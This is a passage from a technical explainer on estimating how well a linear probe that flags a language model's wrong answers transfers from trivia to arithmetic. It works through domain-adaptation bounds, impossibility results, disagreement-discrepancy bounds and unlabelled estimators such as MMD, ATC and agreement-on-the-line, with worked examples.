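No error rate can exceed 1, so the company has learned nothing from this bound, which theorists call vacuous. A 2% error for the domain classifier is a reasonable assumption, given how far apart the arithmetic and factual clusters were in Azizian and colleagues' plots. Even if λ were zero, the classifier would have to mistake one task for the other 32.5% of the time to bring the bound down to 0.5.

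The true bound may be worse still, because the proxy tends to understate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem requires an upper bound. One reason is that training may not find the best domain classifier, which is computationally hard to do with linear classifiers. Another is that the proxy uses a single classifier, while the divergence uses the region where two classifiers disagree.

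The proxy A-distance can be much smaller than the HΔH-divergence. Suppose that along some direction all the factual activations lie near 0, while half of the arithmetic ones lie near −1 and half near +1, and that the tasks differ in no other way. The best single cut-off assigns a quarter of the activations to the wrong task, so the proxy A-distance is 1. Two probes with cut-offs at −0.5 and +0.5 disagree about every factual activation and no arithmetic one, so the HΔH-divergence is 2. This hardly matters for the company, whose bound is already above 1, but it would matter to someone who found a small proxy distance and reported the resulting number as a guarantee.

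The full theorem also adds a term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. With $m$ unlabelled activations from each task and confidence $1-\delta$, it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $D$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of this type can split into two classes in every possible way. For a linear probe, $D$ is the number of inputs plus one. *DRIFT* (2026), which trains detectors on hidden activations, lists 3,584 inputs for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a linear probe of that size, with 10,000 activations from each task and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 10.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 230 million activations from each task. Ben-David and colleagues left the term out of their calculations and said they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

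### A vacuous bound doesn't predict failure

A limit of 1.11 is compatible with an error of 0.05 as well as one of 0.95. To see how a probe can work despite a huge divergence, suppose that arithmetic activations were distributed exactly like factual ones, with right and wrong answers in the same places, except that a constant vector $c$ had been added to each. Suppose also that $c$ is at right angles to the probe's direction $w$. A domain classifier could use $c$ to separate the tasks perfectly. But the probe's score would not change, because

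$$w^\top(h+c)+b = w^\top h+b$$

Its error on arithmetic would still be 0.15. The bound is so loose here because it has to hold for every linear probe, including those that respond to $c$.

Fomin's malicious-prompt data come close to this situation. A classifier could usually tell which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, yet the Llama 3.1 8B probe still classified about 82% of prompts correctly when their dataset was missing from its training data. (An 18-way classifier doesn't give a proxy A-distance directly, but datasets that are so easy to identify would probably lie far apart on that measure too.)

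Distance can still be useful for comparing tasks. When Ben-David and colleagues used clothing reviews as the target, classifiers trained on reviews of more distant kinds of product had higher error, although for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5. So a company with several labelled source tasks might reasonably prefer the nearest, but it should not read the distance as an error rate.

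A small distance between source and target does not guarantee success either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source and target points alternate along a line. All the source points have one label and all the target points have the other. With 100 points of each kind, and classifiers that consist of a single cut-off, the HΔH-divergence is only 0.02. Yet a classifier that fits the source perfectly gets at least 99% of the target points wrong, and λ is 0.99.

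This example satisfies the covariate-shift assumption only because no point occurs in both tasks. The paper then proves that no learning method without target labels can be guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small divergence, or given only covariate shift and a small λ.

A popular remedy is to retrain the classifier with more weight on the source examples that most resemble the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes pairs of problems that look identical without target labels, where reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one problem and makes it much worse in the other.

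### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Swapping every label in the ten-answer table left the scores unchanged, and the same idea shows why no cleverer method can avoid this difficulty. Take the company's labelled factual answers and any number of unlabelled arithmetic activations. Now imagine two worlds. In World A, some labelling $f$ gives the correct marks for the arithmetic answers, and the probe's error is $e$. In World B, every arithmetic mark is the opposite, $1-f$. The probe is right in World B exactly where it was wrong in World A, so

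$$\varepsilon_B(h) = P\big(h(x)\neq 1-f(x)\big) = P\big(h(x)=f(x)\big) = 1-e$$

Everything that the company can observe is the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate $\hat e$ in both. The two true errors are $|1-2e|$ apart, and the estimate must therefore be wrong by at least half of that in one of the worlds. If $e$ is 0.15, the estimate is off by at least 0.35 somewhere. (A method that makes random choices would give the same distribution of estimates in both worlds, so randomness doesn't help.)

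Without further assumptions, the only upper limit on the probe's error that always holds is 100%. The argument works for any labelling, including one in which the probe gets every arithmetic answer right, and flipping every label in that one makes the probe's error 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, reaches the same conclusion about training, that making the activations of two tasks look alike cannot supply labels that the source data never contained.

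The classic bound is consistent with this because the labels enter the bound through λ. In World B the probe's error is 0.85. If the two tasks had identical activations, the divergence would be zero, and λ would have to be at least 0.70 for the bound to hold. If their activations were far apart, λ could be small in both worlds, but the divergence term would make the bound vacuous.

The same problem arises with a less extreme pair of worlds. This matters because a complete reversal may seem far-fetched, although Ying and colleagues' reversed-expectation probe showed a partial one. The company might also rule out World B because it knows from other evidence that its model gets about 10% of word problems wrong, not the 90% that World B implies.

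Suppose the probe flags 220 of 1,000 arithmetic answers, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Error | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World C | 85 | 135 | 15% | 85% |
| World D | 0 | 220 | 32% | 0% |

The activations, scores, number of alarms and share of wrong answers are the same in both rows. Knowing how often the model is wrong lowers the maximum possible error of the probe from 100% to 32%, but the company still can't tell whether the probe catches most of the model's wrong answers or none of them.

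### How many labels it takes to tell the worlds apart

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) uses a related argument to quantify how many labels are needed. It studies classifiers that may return several possible classes and must include the true one at a set rate for each class separately. For an error detector, the closest equivalent is a threshold that catches, say, 90% of wrong answers.

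They construct two target tasks with the same unlabelled data but different ideal thresholds. In the company's case, suppose that in one world the model makes mistakes only on one-step sums, and the probe scores 90% of them above 0.5. In the other world, the model makes the same mistakes plus an equal number on unit conversions, all of which the probe scores below 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 catches 90% of the errors in the first world but only 45% in the second, where catching 90% would require a threshold below 0.2. A method without arithmetic labels must use the low threshold to be safe in both worlds, so in the first it flags many unit conversions that the model got right.

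More unlabelled problems don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of something the two worlds share. Marked answers do help, and Han and colleagues prove that the number needed for each class grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the chosen threshold may lie from the ideal one. Halving this tolerance therefore takes about four times as many marked answers. No method can beat this rate in the worst case.

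These are worst-case results, and Han and colleagues don't suggest that methods without labels fail on every new task. Someone who can justify assuming label shift, for example, has ruled out most of the problem cases and may get a valid guarantee from unlabelled data. Whether the company can get a guarantee therefore depends on which assumption it can defend.

### A bound for one probe

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) replaces λ with an assumption that is easier to examine. Its bound also applies only to the classifier to be deployed, which avoids some of the looseness of covering every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$.

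The disagreement discrepancy between the probe $h$ and a second classifier $h'$ is their disagreement on the target task minus their disagreement on the source task:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \varepsilon_T(h,h') - \varepsilon_S(h,h')$$

If $y^*$ is the true labelling, disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as being wrong. It follows that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*)$$

This is an exact equation, but the company doesn't know $y^*$ for arithmetic. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a classifier that agrees with the probe as much as possible on the source task and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. They assume that the truth is no worse for the probe than the critic is, so that $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

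$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

where the hats mark quantities measured on $n_S$ held-out source examples and $n_T$ held-out target examples.

For a probe with two possible verdicts, training a critic is easy:

1. Label each factual activation with the probe's own verdict.
2. Label each arithmetic activation with the opposite of the probe's verdict.
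3. Fit a logistic regression to these labels.
4. On held-out activations from each task, count how often the critic and the probe disagree.

Suppose the critic disagrees with the probe on 20% of 1,000 held-out word problems and 2% of 1,000 held-out factual answers. The discrepancy is 0.18 and the sampling term at 95% confidence is 0.09, so the limit is 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.42, which is at least a possible error rate, unlike 1.11.

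The argument for the assumption is that the critic is chosen to make the probe look as bad as possible, whereas the true labels are not. If every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source data implies a low error on the target, the error is more likely to be low than the true labelling is to be very complicated. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Rosenfeld and Garg note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so evidence for it has to come from testing the method on tasks with known labels.

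They did so on 11 image-recognition benchmarks. The results below are for ordinary training and for methods that use unlabelled target images but aren't designed to hide the difference between the tasks. The bound can use the network's internal features or its outputs (one raw score per class).

| Method | Average gap from true error | Cases in which the true error was within the predicted limit |
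|---|---|---|
| Bound using internal features | 0.281 | 100% |
| Bound using the network's outputs | 0.150 | 98.9% |
| The same, without the sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% |
| Four estimates that carry no guarantee | 0.067–0.106 | 12–30% |

The bound was almost always valid, but it was pessimistic. With internal features, it overstated the error by 28 percentage points on average.

The bound based on outputs held less often, only 75% of the time, when training had deliberately made source and target features hard to tell apart. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this, because such training also removes the differences that a critic needs. A company that aligns its factual and arithmetic activations before applying the probe should therefore not trust a bound it calculates afterwards.

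### Later corrections to the disagreement bound

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that the original derivation uses a single true labelling for both tasks. If the tasks have different labellings, λ returns to the bound, and calculating it requires target labels. Mishra and Liu then set λ to zero in their own method, as Rosenfeld and Garg had in effect done. If no activation occurs in both tasks, one labelling can always cover both, so the company could accept this step. A change in what the activations mean would then appear as a more complicated $y^*$, and the bound would depend entirely on the assumption about the critic.

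Training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the probe on activations that could have come from either task, which can make the critic too pessimistic. Their improvement gives less weight to target examples that a domain classifier mistakes for source examples, which produced tighter limits in their experiments. It would change little for a company whose domain classifier is wrong only 2% of the time.

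A more serious problem is how the critic is trained. A count of disagreements changes in jumps, so training can't maximise it directly and instead uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the earlier surrogates can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. A critic that disagrees less than it could makes the limit too low, and possibly invalid. Their replacement surrogate found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of task and model.

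An error detector has only two classes, wrong and correct. With two classes, the old and new surrogates are equivalent and both are sound, so the company can keep the logistic regression described above. But Marchant and colleagues also found that, with either surrogate, the bounds failed more often than they should have when the allowed chance of failure was very small. Some of these failures may have occurred because the tests included models trained to hide the difference between tasks. Even so, a limit calculated at 99% confidence probably has less than a 99% chance of holding.

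### Thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples

The image classifiers in these tests had learned their features on the source task. A critic behaves differently with a probe, because the probe reads activations that each contain thousands of numbers and come from a language model that nobody trained to detect errors.

Like an unpenalised probe, a critic with 3,584 inputs can fit a small training set by coincidence. If the company trains its critic on 500 factual and 1,000 arithmetic activations, the critic can agree with the probe on every factual answer and disagree on every arithmetic one. The discrepancy on the training data would then be 1 for any probe, so the company must measure it on held-out activations.

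Held-out data can instead make the limit misleadingly low. A critic that has only memorised 1,500 activations does little better than guess on new ones, so it disagrees with the probe about equally often on both tasks. The measured discrepancy is then close to zero, and the limit comes out near 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24. The company might take this as good news when the limit is low only because the critic had too few examples to learn from.

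Training a critic requires no marked answers, because its labels come from the probe's verdicts. The company can run its model on tens of thousands of factual questions and word problems, fit critics with a range of weight penalties, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. The company needs marked answers only to measure the probe's error on factual questions.

With plenty of data, however, a linear critic can exploit the distance between the tasks. Suppose some direction has nearly the same value for all factual activations and a much higher value for all arithmetic ones. By adding a large multiple of that direction to the probe, the critic can copy the probe on factual answers and flag every word problem. If the probe itself flags 22% of word problems, the two disagree on the other 78%, and the limit is

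$$0.15 + 0.78 + 0.09 = 1.02$$

The critic can always give the verdict that the probe gives less often on arithmetic, so it disagrees with the probe on at least half of the word problems. When the tasks separate this cleanly, the limit can't fall below about 0.65, however good the probe is, and the 20% disagreement in the earlier example would be impossible.

Giving the critic fewer inputs tightens the limit but makes the assumption less likely to hold. Rosenfeld and Garg got their better results by using the network's outputs, one per class. A linear probe has only one score, and a critic that reads only that score is far too limited. If the scores had the same distribution on both tasks, every such critic would have a discrepancy of zero, and the limit would be about 0.24 even in World B, where the probe's error is 0.85.

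A compromise is to give the critic only the top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Rosenfeld and Garg found that using fewer components lowered the limit, and that at some point it became invalid. They also found that a critic with too few components learned to agree with the probe on the source data much more slowly. They turned this warning sign into a score for choosing the number of components, but describe the score as far from perfect.

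### Nobody seems to have tested these bounds on probes

No published study appears to have calculated either bound for a probe on a language model's activations and compared it with the probe's true error on a new task. The closest work uses parts of the theory for other purposes. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) applies a measure related to the HΔH-divergence to the internal representations of models that read both images and text. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) derives a bound with its own version of λ, but for detectors of machine-written text.

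Other researchers have adapted hallucination detectors to new data and reported scores, without guaranteeing how well the detectors will work. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), further training of Gemma 2 9B on error-free text from the target domain raised a linear probe's F1 score from 0.75 to 0.89. *TruthPrInt* (2025) aligns the activations of the training and test data so that a detector can transfer between datasets and even between models. These results suggest that unlabelled data can help improve a detector.

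The company could run the missing test itself on the eight task families for which it already has marked answers. For each family, it would train the probe on the other seven, calculate the disagreement limit without using the left-out family's labels, and use those labels to check whether the true error was within the limit. It should fix the number of principal components beforehand. If arithmetic is exchangeable with the eight families, the chance that the limit holds for all of them and then fails for arithmetic is at most one in nine. That figure depends on the same doubtful assumption as the earlier forecast. If the limit failed for even one of the eight, the company would have little reason to rely on it for arithmetic.

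## Estimate reliability from unlabelled data on the new task

A guaranteed limit on the probe's error on arithmetic will probably be too high to help the company, so it may settle for an estimate with no guarantee. It can run its model on a few thousand word problems without marking the answers, then measure how far the activations and probe scores differ from those on factual questions. It can also estimate how many of the probe's verdicts are correct, but neither method can reveal whether the probe's ranking is reversed.

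### How far the activations have moved

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. A common one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which, unlike the proxy A-distance, doesn't require training a classifier. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activations are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

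It equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. For $m$ factual activations $s_i$ and $n$ arithmetic activations $t_j$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(s_i,s_{i'})+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(t_j,t_{j'})-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,t_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each task, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between tasks. If the two distributions are the same, the result is close to zero. To find out how close it should be, the company can pool the activations, then randomly split them into sets of the original sizes and recalculate the result a thousand times. If the real value is higher than 99% of the values from these random splits, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

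The test will almost certainly find a difference between trivia and arithmetic, which the company already expected, so the size of the MMD is more useful than its significance. The company can calculate the MMD between the factual questions and each of the other task families for which it has marked answers, using the same $\sigma$ throughout, and check whether arithmetic is further from the factual questions than the families on which the probe failed.

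MMD gives one number for a whole task, while the Mahalanobis distance gives one for each answer. Its square is

$$D(h)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the factual activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. A move counts for more if it is in a direction in which the factual activations vary little. The company could use this distance to pick out word problems that are especially unlike its factual data. *TrustMix* (2026), which uses the distance to detect unfamiliar inputs to pretrained models, got a better signal in deeper networks by averaging it over several layers than by using only the last.

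$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. With 500 activations of 3,584 numbers each, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Adding a small constant to every variance makes it invertible, but the directions with almost no real variance can then dominate the distance. *SCARCE* (2026) describes this failure in Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. In 56 of the 64 directions it used, the added constant was larger than the real variance. The distance barely separated the groups of conversations it was supposed to distinguish (by at most 0.19 standard deviations), although it had been the best measure in the paper's image experiment. The company should therefore estimate $\Sigma$ from tens of thousands of factual answers, which don't need to be marked, and drop the directions with almost no variance.

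### How far the probe's scores have moved

A measure that covers the whole activation can miss a shift that affects the probe. If the factual activations follow a normal distribution with 3,584 dimensions, $D$ averages 3,584. A shift that moves every probe score by two standard deviations can raise that average by as little as 4, but could easily make the threshold unusable. The company should compare the scores directly by plotting both distributions, measuring the change in the mean in standard deviations, and counting how many answers the probe flags.

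Some movement is a good sign. The probe flags 50% of the factual answers, half of which are wrong. If a share $\pi$ of the arithmetic answers is wrong and the probe works as well as before, it should flag

$$q = 0.85\,\pi+0.15\,(1-\pi)=0.15+0.70\,\pi$$

With 10% wrong, that is 22%. If the probe still flagged 50%, at least four fifths of its alarms would be false.

Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift solves this kind of equation for $\pi$. The company can also use it to test whether label shift is plausible. If the probe flags 9% of the arithmetic answers, $\pi$ would have to be negative, so something other than the share of errors must have changed. If it flags 60%, $\pi$ would be 64%, which the company can reject if its model gets most public word problems right. A flag rate of 22% passes the test, but a probe that catches no errors can also produce that rate.

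A large change in the scores can still leave the ranking intact, as *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out.

### Four tasks in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the probe flags an answer if the first number is above zero. On the source task, half the answers are wrong. Activations are normally distributed around (1, 0) for wrong answers and (−1, 0) for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The table compares this source task with three possible target tasks. The MMD values use $\sigma=\sqrt{2}$.

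| Task | Squared MMD from source | Average $D$ | Answers flagged | Answers misclassified | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 2 | 50% | 16% | 0.92 |
| All activations move up by 10 | 0.80 | 102 | 50% | 16% | 0.92 |
| All activations move right by 3 | 0.41 | 6.5 | 99% | 49% | 0.92 |
| Wrong and correct answers swap places | 0 | 2 | 50% | 84% | 0.08 |

The upward move produces by far the largest shift but does no harm, because the probe ignores the second number. The move to the right is smaller by both measures, but it makes the probe flag nearly every answer. The ranking doesn't change, so a new threshold would fix the problem. In the last row, all the unlabelled measures match the source task exactly, but the probe misclassifies 84% of the answers.

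So the company should measure the shift both in the whole activation and along the probe's direction.

| Whole activation | Probe scores | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | The old threshold may still work if errors are about as common as before. A reversed ranking remains possible. |
| Large change | Little change | The tasks differ mainly in directions that the probe ignores. This is less reassuring if errors are much rarer on the new task, since the scores of a working probe should then have fallen. |
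| Large change | Large change | The threshold probably needs to move, and the ranking is in doubt. |
| Little change | Large change | The shift is concentrated along the probe's direction, where a measure of the whole activation can miss it. A different share of errors is one possible cause. |

For trivia and arithmetic, the company should expect the second or third row.

### Shift and failure in real probes

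*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad et al., 2026) suggests that the invisible kind of change is common. The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers, using training data progressively less like the test data. They scored each probe with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the probe ranks answers perfectly by quality and 0 if it does no better than chance.

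The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets with short answers. Both probes use Azaria and Mitchell's design.

| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
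| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. Training a probe on a different task didn't always lower its score more than training it on another dataset from the same task, so how different two tasks look is a poor guide to how much the score will drop. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance were no more robust to a change of training data. One scored 0.30 when trained on the test dataset and −0.15 when trained on one other dataset from the same task.

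Stacey and colleagues also plotted the activations for TriviaQA along the directions that best predicted quality in the training data. Good and bad answers were partly separate when the training data came from TriviaQA, but largely overlapped when it came from a different task. Linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the activations still contained the information. The relation between activations and correctness therefore appears to have changed. Such a change is called concept shift, and detecting it requires labelled answers.

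### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates, from the probe's scores alone, what share of the probe's verdicts will be wrong, which a measure of shift doesn't do. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Confidence here means the probe's confidence in its own verdict, not the language model's confidence in its answer. Whether the probe gives an answer a 90% or a 10% chance of being wrong, the probe's confidence is 0.9.

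1. Measure the probe's error on held-out factual answers, which is 15%.
2. Find the confidence cut-off $c$ that 15% of these answers fall below. Suppose it is 0.64.
3. Count the arithmetic answers on which the probe's confidence is below 0.64. If 31% are, the estimated error is 31%.

The low-confidence verdicts don't all have to be wrong for this to work. Some will be right, and some confident verdicts will be wrong. The difference between the estimate and the true error is exactly

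$$\hat\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_T=P_T(\text{low confidence, right verdict})-P_T(\text{high confidence, wrong verdict})$$

Step 2 makes these two shares equal on the factual answers. The estimate for arithmetic is correct if they are equal there too.

A confident probe that ranks answers in reverse violates this condition. Suppose the probe's confidence falls below the cut-off on only 5% of the arithmetic answers, but the probe misjudges 85% of all the answers. ATC then estimates an error rate of 5%, even though at least 80% of the answers received a confident, wrong verdict. The scores look just like those of an excellent probe.

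ATC can fail even when the ranking doesn't reverse. In the two-dimensional example, it correctly estimates an error of 16% for both the source task and the upward move. It also estimates 16% for the swapped labels, where the true error is 84%. For the move to the right, it estimates only 2% when the true error is 49%, because the move takes most scores further from the threshold and so makes the probe look more certain. Checking the scores would have revealed the problem in that case, since the probe flags 99% of the answers. The company should therefore check the score distribution before it calculates ATC.

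### How well ATC has worked on other classifiers

Garg and colleagues tested ATC mostly on image classifiers. When they moved classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to natural variants of the same data, the best version of ATC missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the best older method. The average error rose to between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset, when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of the same object, such as breeds of animal absent from training. Moving an error detector from trivia to arithmetic is probably a bigger change than moving a classifier from one breed to another, so ATC's estimates may be even less accurate there.

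They also proved that no method can be right in general under both covariate shift and label shift, because the same data can fit either explanation and the two imply different error rates.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, comparing ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It counted an estimator as successful on a dataset if the estimator's ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.7 with their true accuracy. ATC succeeded on 19 datasets, including both text datasets. It did well on artificially corrupted images, with correlations of 0.95 on two of the standard sets, but failed on all three datasets in which a misleading cue had been associated with the label during training.

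One of those three was CelebA, a set of face photographs. Most of the blond people in the training data were women, and the classifiers confidently labelled blond men as not blond. ATC's rank correlation was 0.39 on CelebA and 0.05 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. An error detector that has learned to flag obscure subjects could make confident errors in the same way. Even a high rank correlation would be of limited use to the company, which needs to know how accurate one particular probe is, not which of several is best.

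The benchmark also contains a large shift that does little harm. On NICO++, where the image backgrounds change, nine of the ten estimators succeeded. Yu and colleagues suggest that the new backgrounds mostly change the inputs, not the relation between inputs and labels.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A second method compares the predictions of many classifiers. Earlier work found that classifiers that are more accurate on a source dataset are often more accurate on a shifted one, with a nearly linear relationship between the two accuracies. Fitting that line requires labels from the shifted dataset. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on the two datasets often follow nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

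For the company, the simplest version of the method would go as follows.

1. Train at least three probes, and preferably about twenty, on the factual answers.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two probes give the same verdict on held-out factual answers and on arithmetic answers. Twenty probes make 190 pairs.
3. Transform each rate with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which makes the relation straighter. Then fit a line through the pairs:

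$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_S)+b$$

4. Check the fit. If $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains, is below about 0.95, don't use the line.
5. Put a probe's accuracy on the factual answers into the same equation to estimate its accuracy on arithmetic.

Suppose that $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is −0.3. An accuracy of 85% on the factual answers becomes 1.04 after the transformation, and $0.8\times1.04-0.3=0.53$. Converting back gives an estimated accuracy of 70% on arithmetic.

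A more accurate version also uses how often each particular pair agrees on the target. Write $A(h)$ for the transformed accuracy of probe $h$ and $G(h,h')$ for the transformed agreement of a pair. If both follow the same line, then

$$\frac{A_T(h)+A_T(h')}{2}=G_T(h,h')+a\left(\frac{A_S(h)+A_S(h')}{2}-G_S(h,h')\right)$$

We can measure or estimate every term on the right-hand side without target labels. Each pair of probes gives one equation, so with at least three probes we can solve for the accuracy of each.

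In Baek and colleagues' tests, this version's accuracy estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight image datasets where the line fitted well. They were off by about 5 points on two where the fit was poor, Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from different cameras). ATC was off by about 12 points on both. A poor fit was therefore a useful warning of larger errors, which ATC doesn't provide.

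### Probes that differ in the right way

The method works only if the probes make sufficiently different mistakes on the new task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) showed that linear probes can work if they read the features of a large pretrained model, in this case the image model CLIP. An earlier result had seemed to rule out linear probes, because Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched for neural networks but not for linear classifiers trained directly on images.

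The error in estimated accuracy depended heavily on how the probes differed. When each probe started from different random weights, the estimates for corrupted images were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy. The error was 37% when the probes differed only in the order of their training data, and 36% when they used different subsets of the data. In those two cases the probes agreed too often on the new images, so their estimated accuracy was too high. On the corruptions where the agreement line fitted well, probes with different random starting weights had an error of only 5.4%.

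A logistic regression with a weight penalty has only one best solution, so every random start leads to the same probe if training runs to completion. To get different probes, the company would have to train without the penalty, by gradient descent in small steps. With fewer training examples than inputs to the probe, those steps never change the part of the weight vector that is at right angles to all the training activations. That part keeps its random starting values, so the probes can disagree about arithmetic activations that extend in those directions. But the estimate then applies to probes trained in this way, and the penalised probe that the company plans to deploy may not lie on their line.

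Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) later proved, in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, that this pattern can arise in linear classifiers trained by gradient descent from random starting weights, when the data in each class follow a normal distribution. This makes it more plausible that the method works for linear probes, although real activations may not meet the theorem's conditions.

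### When the line is straight and the estimate is wrong

A good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the company reversed every arithmetic mark, each pair of probes would agree as often as before, so the line and its $R^2$ would stay the same. But a probe with a true accuracy of 70% would now be only 30% accurate.

This problem can arise with real data. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) studied a simplified type of neural network in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* and found that disagreement can follow a straight line whether or not the relation between inputs and labels has changed. In their experiments on corrupted photographs and on Camelyon17, disagreement stayed on a line while prediction error showed no clear linear trend. This conflicts with the earlier finding that the two lines appear and disappear together. Both results may be right because the networks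 were different types, but the company can't treat a high $R^2$ as proof that the method is working.

Lee and colleagues also proved that the lines for disagreement and error can have the same slope but different intercepts, which would make the estimate consistently too high or too low. A weight penalty makes the linear relation only approximate. Networks that shared random features but had different training samples didn't follow a line at all, which fits the poor results from probes trained on different subsets.

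A shared shortcut is probably the greatest danger for error detectors. If all twenty probes have learned to flag obscure subjects, they may agree about arithmetic for reasons unrelated to errors. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that with misleading cues in the training data, agreement was higher than accuracy and followed a curve, so an estimate based on agreement would be too optimistic. Wrong labels can make matters worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that, combined with irrelevant features, they can reverse the usual relation, so that classifiers with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy.

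In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, agreement succeeded on 20 of the 29 datasets, one more than ATC. But its failures included Camelyon17 and CheXpert, where it tended to rank worse models above better ones (rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.53, respectively).

### An accuracy estimate is not an AUROC estimate

Both methods estimate accuracy at a particular threshold, which can change while AUROC stays the same. In the two-dimensional example, the move to the right cuts accuracy from 84% to 51% but leaves the AUROC at 0.92. When errors are rare, a probe that flags nothing is highly accurate even if it ranks the answers badly. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that AUROC is an average of accuracies over many shares of positive cases, so one accuracy figure is only a small part of that average.

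If the company knows roughly how often its model is wrong, it can get more out of the estimate. Let $q$ be the share of answers flagged, $\pi$ the share that are wrong and $\varepsilon$ the probe's error. The share of all answers that are both wrong and flagged is

$$\frac{q+\pi-\varepsilon}{2}$$

If the probe flags 22% of answers, 10% of answers are wrong and the probe's estimated error is 31%, then 0.5% of answers are both flagged and wrong. The probe would catch only 5% of the wrong answers while flagging 24% of the correct ones, which is worse than flagging answers at random, even though its estimated accuracy is 69%. But the calculation is very sensitive to the error estimate. If the true error is 26%, the probe catches 30% of the wrong answers, so a 5-point change in the error changes the true-positive rate by 25 points.

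Estimating AUROC directly requires further assumptions. Under pure label shift, the AUROC stays the same as on the source task, so it needs no new estimate. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) covers a case where the mix of groups and labels changes. Its AUROC estimates were accurate in simulations where the data met its assumption, while estimates that ignored the shift were badly biased.

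*AUCp* (2026), a method for detecting abnormal cases, instead assumes that normal cases look the same in both datasets. In the company's terms, correct arithmetic answers would need to have the same scores as correct factual ones. Let $A$ be the chance that a random arithmetic answer, right or wrong, scores higher than a random correct factual answer. If a share $\rho$ of the arithmetic answers is correct, then

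$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{A-0.5\,\rho}{1-\rho}$$

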